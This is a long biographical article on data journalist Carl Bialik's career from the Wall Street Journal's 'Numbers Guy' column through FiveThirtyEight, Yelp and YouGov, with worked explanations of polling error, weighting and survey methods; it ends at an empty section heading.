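# Carl Bialik: from the Wall Street Journal's "Numbers Guy" to polling at YouGov

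## The Numbers Guy column at the Wall Street Journal, 2005 to 2013

Carl Bialik is an American data journalist. From 2005 to 2013 he wrote "The Numbers Guy," a Wall Street Journal column about the statistics that turn up in news, business and politics. Nate Silver then hired him as a reporter at FiveThirtyEight. In 2017 he moved to the review site Yelp as data science editor. Since 2021 he has worked at the polling company YouGov, as U.S. politics editor and vice president of data science.

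### From protein physics to the newsroom

As a sophomore at the Bronx High School of Science, Bialik joined a biophysics laboratory at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, where Bill Laws and his group used lasers to make molecules glow. The researchers used this glow, or fluorescence, to work out features of a molecule's structure, such as which parts rotate and which stay still. Bialik worked on proteins and came up with a way to help interpret the data. Laws called it "Carl's Parameter," and the name appeared in Bialik's recommendation letters for the Westinghouse Science Talent Search, a national contest for high school students. The Society for Science's *Westinghouse Science Talent Search 1997* lists him among that year's finalists.

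Bialik majored in mathematics and physics at Yale and thought he might make a career of research. He also covered sports, technology and other topics for The Yale Herald, a student weekly. He told Laura Vanderkam, who profiled him for Scientific American in December 2008 (*Striking a Blow for Mathematical Accuracy in the Media*), that by the end the paper was probably taking more of his time than any math or physics project. After graduating he went to Uganda with a friend to freelance, found few buyers for articles about the country, and came back to New York. The Journal hired him as a copy editor in winter 2002, and he later moved to reporting on technology. On the side he co-edited Gelf Magazine, where his column Blurb Racket checked critics' quotes in film and book advertisements against the original reviews, much as he would soon check statistics.

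### How the column began

The Numbers Guy first appeared in January 2005. EriDay (2005), in *Newsy Numbers*, had linked to it on the technology forum Slashdot by January 13. The column ran on the Journal's website, outside the paywall. Sree Sreenivasan, who recommended it to journalists at Poynter (2005), a training institute for the press, counted it among the free articles the site used to attract subscribers. By then Bialik had left the Journal's staff and was writing as a freelancer. His work later appeared in the printed paper as well, including *Making a Stat Less Significant* (2011) on page A5.

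In *Carl Bialik on Being the Numbers Guy*, Keefer's (2005) interview for the Columbia Journalism Review, Bialik credited the idea for the column to the managing editor of the online Journal, whose skepticism about numbers had grown into something of a fascination. Some short biographies instead call Bialik the column's creator. Vanderkam reports that William Grueskin, later a deputy managing editor of the paper, picked Bialik to write it. Grueskin told her that Bialik's math ability was unusual for a newsroom, and that "there are a lot of really bad numbers out there." Bialik did not name his editor in the 2005 interview, but he very likely meant Grueskin.

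His first subject was bird flu. Officials at the World Health Organization had put the possible death toll of a pandemic at 7 million to more than 100 million, according to *Trying to count future flu deaths* (2004), a post on a public health blog. Bialik complained that "big numbers get headlines while honest uncertainty usually doesn't," and that news organizations, including the Journal's own website, had repeated the 100 million figure without conveying how arbitrary it was.

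Some Slashdot readers were unimpressed. One looked for articles that presented the 100 million figure as fact, found none, and suggested that Bialik was the one abusing facts. Another replied that Bialik had only accused the press of too little caution, which seems right. A third called the column a PR stunt, meant to make the Journal look careful while its reporting stayed the same. Bialik could do little in a column to refute that, but he had named his own publication among the culprits in the first installment, and he later gave poor marks to a polling project that the Journal's website was involved in.

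### How he tested a number

Keefer asked Bialik why reporters question people more readily than they question figures. Bialik thought dislike of math was part of the reason. But checking most doubtful figures takes no advanced training. It requires reading the source document, and on deadline it is quicker to phone the other side for a comment. Numbers also have an authority they may not deserve. Once a reporter cites an estimate, it looks like a solid fact, "even if what lies beneath the number isn't much at all." Bialik later wrote a column about Rich Holden of the Dow Jones Newspaper Fund, who ran numeracy sessions for journalists. According to *Rich Holden* (2006), a post on a journalism blog, Holden complained that many journalists get through college without a math or statistics class.

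Repetition makes this worse. The first article about a figure may explain where it came from and how far to trust it. The follow-up has one paragraph for background, so the reporter keeps the figure and drops the cautions. After a few rounds, the next reporter searches the archives, finds the number in many respectable places, and takes that as confirmation. Bialik called this the Nexis effect, after the news database.

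Bialik blamed bad figures mostly on politicians, advocacy groups and publicists, who put numbers into press releases and speeches because they know reporters will repeat them. He saw honest researchers as a smaller source of trouble, with errors tending to arise when editors who had never spoken to the scientist reworked the story. He rated sports and business reporters as the most careful, because numbers are the core of their work and, in business, mistakes soon show up in the stock market. Feature writers worried him more, because a trend story needs a figure near the top, and there may be only one, often from a group with a stake in the trend. He admitted that all this was anecdotal.

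Most readers have no time to track down a study, so Bialik offered them some rough ways to judge a number. They should be very suspicious of a figure without a source. If there is a source, they should ask what it stands to gain, since an industry group, for example, has an interest in making piracy look like a large problem. They should also ask how anyone could have measured the figure. Monthly iPod sales can be measured because so many stores scan bar codes at the till, but a proper count of the cell phones that passengers leave in taxis would cost more than buying everybody a new phone.

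He also told Keefer that he would be happier if the news contained fewer numbers, because there were more numbers in circulation than good ones. When a reporter admits that no credible data exist on a trend, he said, readers can at least judge for themselves whether it sounds real.

A figure could come from an excellent source and still be wrong by the time it reached the public. Campaigners and journalists often repeated that 330 family farms disappear each week. Bialik traced the claim to the farm census that the U.S. Department of Agriculture carries out every five years. The 2002 census counted nearly 87,000 fewer farms than the 1997 one. Five years is 260 weeks, and 87,000 divided by 260 is about 334, so the arithmetic behind the slogan was fine. The trouble lay in the word "family." Only 13,000 of the lost farms were individual or family farms, which works out to 50 a week. The slogan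 overstated the loss more than sixfold. (Even the 50 is a net figure: subtracting one census from another shows how far the total fell, and leaves out farms that closed while others opened.)

The claim that "one in five children has been sexually solicited online" relied on a broad definition of solicitation. The figure came from *Risk factors and impact of online sexual solicitation of youth*, a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,501 regular internet users aged 10 to 17, conducted between August 1999 and February 2000. Nineteen percent had received an unwanted sexual solicitation in the past year, and a quarter of those reported high levels of distress. Bialik pointed out that "solicitation" included any unwanted sexual talk, even from people the child knew, and any sexual talk at all with someone over 18. Only 24% of the solicitations came from people who identified themselves as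 adults. Most of the rest came from other minors, or people posing as minors. The survey was respectable and could inform readers who knew the definition, but few people who heard the slogan ever saw the definition. Howley (2006) reported in *The Stone Phillips Standard* that in April 2006, six years after the interviews, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales was warning that one in five children online "is now solicited."

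In a 2007 column, Bialik examined another popular statistic that was based on almost no data. Low-income children were said to get 25 hours of shared reading with their parents before starting school, while middle-income children got 1,000 to 1,700. Bialik traced the higher figure to a 1990 book by Marilyn Jager Adams, who had estimated the time she spent reading with her son John. He wrote that one could just as well predict that every middle-income child would earn a degree in psychology and statistics, since John had.

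*Challenge those numbers* (2005), a blogger's account of two columns from that April, quotes Bialik on an Associated Press story in which Canadian police estimated that 100,000 websites carried images of child sexual abuse. The police had taken the figure from a three-year-old article in a defunct magazine, which had taken it from a U.S. agency that no longer existed. The agency's successor could not find the original source. The other column examined an activist's claim on CNN, made during a fight over foster care in Texas, that children in foster homes with same-sex parents were 11 times as likely to suffer sexual abuse. Bialik found that she had misread a little-known Illinois study by an antigay researcher, which had reached her through several conservative websites. He also checked a Texas gay rights lobbyist's statement to reporters that the proposed ban could affect 2,000 to 2,500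 foster children. He judged that this number was probably inflated too, and that its assumptions had a weakness also found in the antigay researcher's work.

### Grading the pollsters

Unlike most of these statistics, polls could be checked against a later event. After the midterm elections of November 2006, several polling firms each claimed to be the most accurate in the business. In *Grading the Pollsters*, Bialik (2006) checked their claims against the results of dozens of races.

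Bialik first had to decide how to measure a poll's accuracy. Most experts agreed that picking the winner is a poor test. After the polls wrongly had Thomas Dewey beating Harry Truman in 1948, researchers at the Social Science Research Council considered eight ways to score a poll and chose to compare the leading candidate's predicted share with the actual share. That method can miss large errors in the gap between the candidates. After the 1996 election, Warren Mitofsky, a pioneer of exit polling, reviewed the council's list and preferred another method, which compares the predicted gap with the actual gap. If a poll has candidate A ahead by 3 points and A wins by 10, the error is 7 points. If B wins by 5, the error is 8. Bialik used Mitofsky's method on five polling operations that had been active in many states.

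| Polling operation | Average error on the gap, Senate races | Average error on the gap, governors' races |
|---|---|---|
| Mason-Dixon (phone) | under 4 points (15 races) | under 3.4 points (14 races) |
| Rasmussen (phone) | under 4 points (25 races) | 3.8 points (30 races) |
| SurveyUSA (phone) | slightly over 4 points (18 races) | 4.4 points (18 races) |
| Zogby (phone) | slightly over 4 points (10 races) | did not poll |
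| Zogby (online) | 8.6 points (19 races) | 8.3 points |

Zogby's online polls had picked 18 of 19 Senate winners, which the firm publicized. But in Wisconsin they gave Herb Kohl a 9-point lead, and he won by 37. Rasmussen had the losing candidate ahead by 2 points in the Minnesota governor's race, which his opponent won by 1. Judged only on picking the winner, the Wisconsin poll would rate higher than the Minnesota one, though it missed the margin by 28 points and the Minnesota poll missed by 3. John Zogby conceded that his online polls "just blew it" in two governors' races. He suggested that they may have been less accurate because they ended one to two weeks before the vote, while other firms kept calling until the final week.

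Bialik declined to name a winner among the pollsters. He noted that Pollster.com's simple average of the five latest polls in a state was more accurate than most of the individual firms. A Pollster.com writer praised the column in a post that HuffPost now hosts, but pointed out that it covered few firms and that Zogby was the only online pollster among them. This seriously limits Bialik's remark that phone polls tended to do better than online ones, because he had compared several phone operations with a single online one, whose polls also closed early. The same writer observed that Zogby had run nearly all of those online surveys for the Journal's website. Bialik had disclosed the connection in milder terms, mentioning in parentheses a joint project that covered "some" of the races.

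### What a poll can measure

Several other columns took Bialik into how polls work, and between them they illustrate most of the terms a reader needs.

A pollster questions a sample, a small group meant to represent a larger population. How the pollster picks the group matters more than its size. In 2006 Bialik looked at a study by the pay-data company Salary.com of what a mother's work would cost at market wages. The company had emailed 30,000 users of its site to get answers from 400 mothers. *Mom's Pay* (Blumenthal, 2006) took up the point, explaining that 200 people can describe a population of 5.6 million within a predictable range of error, provided that chance alone selects them. The Salary.com respondents were instead site users who chose to answer an email. The classic example of such a failure is a 1936 magazine poll, conducted by mail, that put Alf Landon at 55.4% of the vote before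 he lost heavily to Franklin Roosevelt. *The Politics of Public Opinion*, a textbook chapter, explains that only some of the people who received the poll's cards sent them back.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. Bialik encountered one in August 2006, when the Wine and Spirits Wholesalers of America, a trade group that had long fought online alcohol sales, announced that "millions" of minors were buying alcohol on the internet. The research firm had surveyed 1,001 young people from such a panel. Of these, 2.1%, or about 21 people, had bought alcohol online, which the researchers extrapolated to 551,000 buyers nationwide. Techdirt's *Group Behind Biased Online Alcohol Survey Drunk On Misinformation* (2006) reports that the "millions" came from a different question, which asked whether respondents knew somebody who had bought alcohol online. Several respondents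 could know the same buyer, so this question could count one buyer many times.

The firm had tried to correct its sample by weighting for age, sex, ethnicity and region. Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. If a panel has too few 14-year-olds, for example, each one counts for more. The firm told Bialik that it had no way to adjust for how much time respondents spent online, which was the trait most likely to distort the answer in a survey about online shopping. Weighting works only on traits that the pollster has measured, and only to the extent that those traits correlate with people's answers.

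A question's wording can also change a poll's result, which is called a wording effect. In early 2006, Bialik wrote about half a dozen polls on the Bush administration's wiretapping program that had produced conflicting results. The differences seemed to depend mainly on how pollsters described the people under surveillance. In a poll by CBS News and The New York Times, 28% of respondents were willing to let the government regularly monitor the calls and emails of "ordinary Americans," but 68% were willing when the question was about Americans "that the government is suspicious of." The same poll told a random half of respondents that President Bush had approved the wiretaps as necessary to reduce the threat of terrorism, and 53% approved. The other half read a version without that reason, and 46% approved. That version also dropped the title "President," so the reason may not account for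 the whole 7-point difference. An order effect is a similar change caused by earlier questions in a survey. People who have just answered several questions about terrorist attacks may view wiretaps more favorably than people who haven't.

The margin of error covers none of this. It is the range around a poll figure that allows for the chance of who happened to land in the sample, and for no other source of error. Suppose a pollster draws 1,000 people at random and half of them answer yes. For a yes-or-no question the variance of the answers is p × (1 − p), where p is the share who answer yes. At one half this comes to 0.25, the largest value it can take. Dividing by the number of respondents and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's share and the population's: √(0.25/1000) = 0.0158, or 1.6 points. About 95 random samples in 100 fall within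 1.96 standard errors of the truth, and

1.96 × √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 points either way. To halve that, the pollster needs four times as many people. For answers near 0% or 100% the margin shrinks; at 10% it is just under 2 points.

The margin of error on the gap between two candidates is about twice as large as the margin on one candidate's share, because a voter who switches from one to the other moves the gap by two votes. In a close race, a random poll of 600 people would miss the gap by a little over 3 points on average, just by chance. The phone pollsters in Bialik's table missed by around 4 points, so they did about as well as could be expected.

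Real polls also have other sources of error. Pew Research Center surveyed 2,928 adults in August 2006 and gave a margin of 2.0 points. The simple formula yields 1.8, but weighting usually widens the range somewhat. Pew also warned that question wording and the practical difficulties of telephone surveys could add error. According to Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error*, researchers who compared 4,221 late-campaign polls with election results put the historical margin at 6 to 7 points, about double what pollsters usually report.

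The formula also assumes a random sample. The alcohol survey was published with a margin of error of plus or minus 3 points, though all its respondents had volunteered. Pollsters who use opt-in panels often publish such a margin, but it is valid only if the panel, after weighting, behaves like a random sample.

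## Reporting at FiveThirtyEight and data work at Yelp, 2013 to 2021

In November 2013 Bialik left the Journal for FiveThirtyEight, a website that Nate Silver was rebuilding with the sports network ESPN. Silver had started it in 2008 as a blog that combined election polls into forecasts. He named it after the 538 members of the Electoral College, which formally chooses the president. In 2012 he correctly predicted the presidential winner in all 50 states, and ESPN bought the site the next year. ABC News, its last owner, closed it in March 2025 and took its archive of articles offline in May 2026.

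On November 19, Beaujon (2013) reported for Poynter that FiveThirtyEight's new hires included Bialik as a senior writer and Harry Enten, who would cover politics. Adweek's *Morning Media Newsfeed* listed Bialik's beat as news. The site would also cover sports, economics, science and lifestyle, according to TheWrap's *ESPN, Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight Hire Key Editorial Team*, and Silver called his recruits "our own Moneyball team," after the book about statistics in baseball. When the site launched in March 2014, Silver played down his 2012 forecast as "a tremendously overrated accomplishment" (Poynter, 2014). He was more interested in using data to work out how far the lessons of one event apply to others.

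### Polling the pollsters

In 2006 Bialik had graded polling firms by comparing their numbers with election results. At FiveThirtyEight he began surveying pollsters. The site's notes on the project, *Poll of Pollsters*, list seven rounds between September 2014 and October 2016. Commercial and academic pollsters took part, including some who worked for openly liberal or conservative organizations. Some polled online and others by phone.

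| Round began | Replies | What the headline reported |
|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2014 | 26 | Pollsters expected greater error in the midterms |
| October 12, 2014 | 24 | They said they followed ethical standards, but were less sure about their peers |
| October 24, 2014 | 26 | They did not know every detail of how their own polls were made |
| November 5, 2014 | 17 | Most thought polling had done well that year |
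| December 11, 2015 | 26 | Most thought their reputations had worsened |
| February 2, 2016 | 8 | The Iowa caucuses had taught them to keep polling until the end |
| October 8, 2016 | 33 | They expected Hillary Clinton to win |

With 26 replies, one person changing an answer moves a result by about 4 percentage points. The notes don't say how many people were invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate. The replies were closer to a set of short interviews than to a survey representative of the industry.

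Pollsters could choose whether to be named for each answer. FiveThirtyEight published the attributed answers in one file and the anonymous ones in another, where it sorted each column alphabetically so that nobody could match one person's replies across questions. Anonymity probably made pollsters franker about their competitors, but it kept readers from seeing what a critic stood to gain, which Bialik had told readers in 2005 to ask about any source. The ethics result is also hard to interpret. Pollsters who cut corners may have ignored the questionnaire, in which case the respondents could have been right about both themselves and their peers, or the respondents may have flattered themselves.

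In the first round, pollsters made predictions that could be checked against events. Political Wire's *Polling the Pollsters* (2014) excerpts the article's main findings. Most pollsters expected Republicans to win the Senate narrowly. Many found that fewer people were responding than in 2012, and more pollsters expected polling error to grow than to shrink.

They were right about the error. Republicans took the Senate, as most polls had indicated, but HuffPost reported that the polls had generally understated Republican margins. Wang (2014), in *Exceptionally Low Turnout Can Account For Polling Errors*, wrote that Democrats fell short of expectations by an average of over 5 points, the largest such error in more than 20 years. He linked the error to turnout, the lowest since 1942, because Democrats fell furthest short in states where fewer people voted. A poll can describe the public accurately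 and still miss the result if pollsters misjudge who will vote.

It therefore seems odd that most of the 17 pollsters who answered the round that began the day after the election thought polling had done well. They may have been judging by who won the Senate, which is a poor test of a poll, as Bialik had explained in 2006. Pollsters whose own polls had just done badly may also have been less likely to respond.

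### Missing Trump's win

The last round drew the most replies. In the questionnaire, FiveThirtyEight (2016) listed Bialik's email address as the contact and asked for about half an hour of each pollster's time. It told pollsters that presidential polls in the final 21 days had missed by 3.6 points on average since 2000, and asked whether the 2016 polls would do better or worse. It also asked them to estimate each candidate's percentage chance of winning and to grade FiveThirtyEight's own pollster ratings from A+ to F. Another question was about a New York Times experiment in which different pollsters had got very different results from the same data. Bialik asked whether pollsters should report a larger margin of error or scrap the way they reported it entirely.

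Donald Trump won on November 8. Roll Call's *What Went Wrong With the Polls?* (2016) noted that FiveThirtyEight's polling averages had been off by two to seven points in Florida, North Carolina, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, all of which he won. Bialik and Enten went back to pollsters that month to ask why they had missed his win.

Roll Call also offered explanations, including voters who no longer answered their phones, Trump supporters too embarrassed to admit their choice, and a strong Republican effort to get people to the polls. It cited a post by Bialik about a Supreme Court decision that had weakened the Voting Rights Act, which he pointed out affected Georgia, North Carolina and Arizona. Officials closed hundreds of polling places after the decision, and such closures can keep people from voting after they have told a pollster they will. But the decision can't account for the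 polling misses in Wisconsin, Ohio and Pennsylvania, which had not been under the part of the law that the court struck down.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, appointed a committee to investigate the 2016 polls. Forecasters using the polls had put Clinton's chance of winning at anywhere from 71% to over 99%, according to AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report*, and the result surprised even Trump's own pollsters. The committee found the most evidence for two causes of the polling errors. Some voters moved to Trump in the last days, after many polls had finished. Many state polls also sampled too many college graduates, who leaned toward Clinton, and did not weight by education to correct for it.

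An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose graduates prefer Clinton by 12 points and everyone else prefers Trump by 8. If half the people in a sample are graduates, the poll has Clinton ahead by 2 points:

0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 2.

If graduates are really 40% of voters, the race is tied:

0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 8 = 0.

Interviewing more people would not help, because a larger sample with the same mix of people gives the same 2-point lead.

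The late movement toward Trump was a familiar kind of problem. After Iowa, the pollsters in Bialik's February 2016 round had concluded that they should poll until the end of a campaign.

One national poll, by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times, had consistently pointed to a Trump victory. It questioned the same group of people online repeatedly, and Bialik had asked other pollsters in his October questionnaire whether that was a smart approach. Roll Call presented it as a poll that curious people might learn from. But national polls measure the popular vote, which Trump lost, so the poll's estimate of the margin was less accurate than its reputation suggests.

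### A crime wave in 60 cities

Bialik's reporting on crime was closer to his old column. In May 2015 Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in the Journal of a "new nationwide crime wave." She blamed the "Ferguson effect," the idea that police had pulled back in response to public hostility after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. On August 31 The New York Times reported sharply rising murder rates and listed ten cities with increases ranging from 4% in Philadelphia to 76% in Milwaukee. The FBI did not publish national figures for 2015 until about a year later.

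Bialik's answer appeared on September 11, with a headline saying that scare headlines had exaggerated the crime wave. He and his colleagues had collected homicide counts for the 60 most populous cities. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, used the data that October. Their report, *Is Violent Crime in the United States Increasing?*, describes how the reporters gathered the counts from police websites, state crime programs, news reports and a survey by an association of police chiefs, and sometimes contacted police departments directly. Some cities' counts ended on May 31, while others ran to September 7.

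Homicides were up 16% overall. They rose by 20% or more in 26 cities and fell in 20, none of which were on the Times's list.

The reporters then tested whether each city's change was larger than chance would explain. They treated the 2014 rate as the city's true rate, expressed it as homicides per second, and calculated how often it would produce a count at least as high as the one for 2015. They called an increase statistically significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. Cities with few killings need a much larger percentage increase to reach that threshold. If homicides occur independently at a steady rate, a city that had 20 in 2014 would need 29 in 2015, a rise of 45%, while a city that had 100 would need 118, a rise of 18%.

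Sixteen of the 60 cities had statistically significant increases in homicides. Only about 3 would have by chance alone, so the increase was real, and the overall rise was also statistically significant. But such swings were not rare. In 2005, 15 of the same cities had significant increases, and the long national decline in homicide still continued.

The reporters acknowledged that they had ignored population growth, which could lead them to find too many increases. They also noted that better medical care has the opposite effect, because more people survive being shot or stabbed. The 2014 counts were also subject to chance, and treating them as exact makes the test too easy to pass, so fewer than 16 cities may have had a clear increase. But failing the test doesn't show that nothing changed, especially in a city with few homicides. The Congressional Research Service wrote in its summary that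 the analysis "suggests that violent crime is not increasing." That claim went beyond the data, which covered only homicides and showed them rising.

Later figures support Bialik's count more than his headline. UMSL's *Richard Rosenfeld's National Institute of Justice report continues to garner attention* (2016) says that Rosenfeld, a criminologist, found an average rise of 17% in 56 large cities over all of 2015 and described the increases as nearly unprecedented. LAist, citing FBI data, reported that murders rose by nearly 11% nationally and violent crime by nearly 4%. The increase in murders was large, but it started from a very low level. The homicide rate was 4.5 per 100,000 people in 2014, so an 11% rise would bring it to about 5, less than half its post-1960 peak of 10.2.

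The evidence gave less support to the Ferguson effect. Roodman (2016) cited Bialik's article in *America's Recently Heralded Urban "Crime Wave" May Already Have Peaked* and checked the trend using daily crime records. Property crime had kept falling, even though burglars and thieves seem the most likely to notice when police are less active. A later statistical study of large cities, *Did de‐policing cause the increase in homicide rates?*, found no link between falling arrests and rising homicides.

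### The Yelp Economic Average

Bialik joined Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses, as data science editor in February 2017. In the announcement, which Talking Biz News reprinted, Travis Brooks of Yelp described him as FiveThirtyEight's lead news writer. Brooks wrote that Bialik would use Yelp's data to study the economy, write up the findings on the company's blog, and be "the go-to guy" for journalists, economists and academics who wanted to understand the data.

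His main economic product was the Yelp Economic Average, which he and the data scientist Samuel Hansen introduced in January 2019. It tracked 30 kinds of business, such as bars, gas stations and divorce lawyers, using the number of businesses and the interest that consumers showed in them on Yelp. Yelp (2019) published the method in a press release:

1. For each kind of business, count the businesses on Yelp in the quarter. Separately, count consumer interest.
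2. Divide consumer interest by the interest in a set of baseline categories outside the 30, to remove the effects of the seasons and of Yelp's own growth.
3. Divide each result by its value in the same quarter of 2016, and multiply by 100.
4. Rescale the two sets of scores so that they vary by the same amount.
5. Take the median of the 30 scores for business numbers and the median of the 30 for consumer interest, then average the two medians.

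If interest in bars has grown by 10% since 2016 and interest in the baseline categories by 20%, the score for bars is 100 × 1.10/1.20, or about 92. The score is below 100 because bars have a smaller share of the interest, even though more people are looking them up. So if a recession cut interest in every category equally, this half of the index would not move. The median keeps one unusual category from moving the whole index. In early 2019 the score for junk haulers rose by 7.2 points, which Yelp connected to the tidying expert Marie Kondo, while the overall index rose by 0.8.

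Dividing by the same quarter of 2016 makes steady growth look like a jump every first quarter, with no change in between. If the number of businesses grows by 1% every quarter, all four quarters of 2017 score about 104, because each comes four quarters after its base. The first quarter of 2018 comes eight quarters after its base, so the score jumps to about 108. In April 2019 Yelp reported a third first-quarter rise in a row and said that seasonality was not the cause, but its published method could have produced that pattern by itself.

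VentureBeat's *Yelp wants to start measuring the health of the U.S. economy* (2019) covered the index's first release, which showed a fall from 100.7 to 98.5 in the last quarter of 2018, and said this might be an early sign of a downturn. Three months later Yelp suggested that a small rebound could be an early sign of a turnaround. The U.S. economy kept growing through 2019. VentureBeat also printed a score of 187.61 for Buffalo, which is almost certainly an error. It would mean that the city's index had nearly doubled since 2016, and Bialik and Hansen had called Philadelphia the most vibrant local economy in the Northeast.

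Yelp had good reason to use its data. Official figures on local economies can take years to appear, and *Nowcasting the Local Economy* found that Yelp data could usefully complement them in close to real time. Bialik alluded to such research in the 2019 press release. The research supports the raw data more than it supports the index, which depended on Yelp's choice of categories, baselines and formula.

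### Publishing an employer's numbers

As a columnist, Bialik had blamed many bad statistics on press releases from organizations with something to gain, and at Yelp he was quoted in such releases. An earlier Yelp report, on the last quarter of 2017, ranked Charleston, South Carolina, first in the country for business growth. CRDA, the region's development alliance, reported the ranking and quoted Bialik as saying that a growing business population is "a strong sign of economic health."

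Yelp had an interest in these figures, though not obviously in making the economy look good or bad. The DataFace, a contractor that built the index's website, listed among the project's goals to "drive press for the Yelp brand." A slump serves that goal as well as a boom. When the pandemic made people anxious about local businesses, Yelp published reports more often, and the one for the second quarter of 2020 brought more than 400 pieces of press coverage. The pressure in such a job is to find something newsworthy every quarter, even when the index has moved by less than a point. Yelp published its method, which lets outsiders look for weaknesses like the first-quarter jump. But unlike the pollsters' answers at FiveThirtyEight, the counts behind the index came from a company that was also seeking the publicity.

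## Editing political polls at YouGov, and how AI became part of the job

Bialik moved to YouGov in 2021. His first article there, written with Linley Sanders and Delia Bailey that September, was about which states would want to outlaw abortion if the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. As at Yelp, he was publishing figures his employer produced, but he knew polling well from years of writing about pollsters.

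YouGov began running online surveys in Britain in 2000 and expanded to the United States in 2006. It works for paying clients, who decide whether to publish their results. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, its editorial staff also run their own surveys to inform the public.

Much of Bialik's work is on the Economist/YouGov poll, which comes out most weeks and covers current news. YouGov's *August 7* (2026), for example, has results from 1,589 adults on gun laws, marijuana, President Trump's age and his plan to replace the White House's East Wing with a ballroom. YouGov's profile page for Bialik also lists the yearly Trust in Media survey about the news sources Americans use and trust. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, he published polls of seven states, which showed tight races for Senate and governor in each. He also covers lighter subjects, such as the foods Americans hate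 most and how they think fictional characters would vote.

### From volunteers to a national sample

All of these polls rely on an opt-in panel. Anyone can join, and members earn points they can exchange for small amounts of money. But YouGov chooses which members may take each survey, so people who feel strongly about a topic can't just choose to take the poll on it.

Choosing well is the hard part, because volunteers differ from the public. YouGov's main answer has been sample matching, which YouGov (2026) describes roughly as follows:

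1. Start with detailed records that represent the whole adult population. YouGov uses the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, and adds estimates of how people vote.
2. Draw a random sample of these records, in the right proportions by age, race, gender, education and voter registration. YouGov has no way to contact the people in it.
3. For each person in that sample, find the most similar panel member who has completed the survey.
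4. Weight the matched panel members to correct the differences that remain.

In the third step, a computer scores how far apart two people are on each trait, multiplies each score by the importance of the trait, and adds up the results. Suppose a ten-year age gap counts as 1 and a difference in having a degree counts as 2. For a 40-year-old graduate in the random sample, a 45-year-old graduate on the panel is at a distance of 0.5 and a 40-year-old without a degree is at a distance of 2, so the 45-year-old gets the place.

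To weight the sample, YouGov combines the matched panel members with the government records and fits a model that estimates, from a person's traits, how likely they are to have come from the records. Panel members with high estimates are the kinds of people the panel has too few of, so their answers count for more. YouGov may then adjust the sample again by traits such as education or past vote, and it trims very large weights so that no single respondent has too much influence.

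The method assumes that people who join the panel answer the survey the same way, on average, as people with the same traits who don't join. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. YouGov calls it plausible in most cases, because it matches on so many traits. The panel must also contain every kind of person YouGov wants to match. YouGov gives the example of computer use, which it can't match on because everyone on the panel has used a computer.

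### The 2024 presidential estimates

Elections give pollsters a rare chance to check such assumptions. In 2024 Bialik was one of four named authors of YouGov's estimates of the presidential vote in every state. Douglas Rivers, the company's chief scientist, and Bailey led the team that built the model, according to a methodology guide that Bialik contributed to (YouGov, 2024). The estimates are therefore a test of YouGov's methods more than of Bialik's judgment.

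The model uses multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP. Even a huge national survey has few respondents in Wyoming, and few young or rural voters in some larger states. The regression uses all the interviews to estimate how people's traits and location relate to their vote. Where interviews are scarce, it relies more on interviews with similar people elsewhere. Post-stratification then applies these patterns to everyone in the national voter file, a database of registered voters, and adds up the predictions for each state.

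For each voter, the model estimates the chance of voting at all, then the chance of choosing a major-party candidate, and then the chance of choosing each one. Take an invented voter with a 70% chance of voting, a 98% chance of backing a major party if she does, and a 55% chance of preferring Kamala Harris to Donald Trump. She adds

0.70 × 0.98 × 0.55 ≈ 0.38

of a vote to Harris's total and about 0.31 to Trump's.

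YouGov published its last estimates on November 1, after interviewing 57,784 registered voters in the final week of October. Rivers, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Kamala Harris leads Donald Trump narrowly*, put Harris ahead 50% to 47%. They gave her 240 of the 270 electoral votes needed to win and Trump 218, with 80 too close to call. Trump won the popular vote 49.8% to 48.3%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the Electoral College 312 to 226, according to OPB's *Trump falls just below 50% in popular vote* (2024). He won all six states YouGov had rated tossups, and Michigan, which it had given to Harris.

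The national estimate of the gap between the candidates, the measure Bialik used in his 2006 column, was off by about 4.5 points. The companion estimates for Congress, in *Democrats lead narrowly in the House* (Rivers, Bailey and colleagues, 2024), were right about a Republican Senate but wrong about the House, which Republicans kept.

Rivers discussed the miss a week after the election, on a panel transcribed in the Hoover Institution's *Polling* (2024). He said the polls, including YouGov's, had been one to two points too Democratic for the third election in a row. He seems to have meant the error on each candidate's share, which is about half the error on the gap between the candidates. On that measure, YouGov's national estimate was off by a little over 2 points.

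Rivers said the margin of error didn't explain the misses, because the polls erred in the same direction everywhere. Chance would have made them too high in some states and too low in others. He would have liked to promise an end to this bias, he said, but "frankly, we don't know how to do it."

Another possible explanation is that voters changed their minds after the last interviews. Kathy Frankovic, a consultant to YouGov, raised it in Research World's *The US Pre-Election Polls* (2024). Exit polls found that 4% of voters decided in the last three days and favored Trump by 6 points, and that another 3% decided earlier in the final week and favored him by 12. Together they would have moved the national gap by

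0.04 × 6 + 0.03 × 12 = 0.6 points,

which leaves most of the 4.5 unexplained. Rivers also saw no late swing among the voters YouGov had been interviewing repeatedly.

Frankovic pointed out that YouGov's final Electoral College projection included two scenarios, one favoring each candidate, and that one came very close to the result. But YouGov deserves little credit for that, because with a scenario for each candidate, one was almost certain to be right.

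AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) judged the public polls largely accurate. At the Hoover event, Daron Shaw, who helps run the Fox News poll, put the average national polling error at about 2.6 points, so YouGov's model did worse than average.

YouGov published a review of its polling in Britain's 2024 general election (YouGov, 2024), but seems not to have published a similar one for the United States. It also keeps a page listing 11 elections it has "correctly called," from Wales to South Australia, none of them American. The page leaves out the misses, so readers can't use it to judge accuracy.

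### Why matching was not enough

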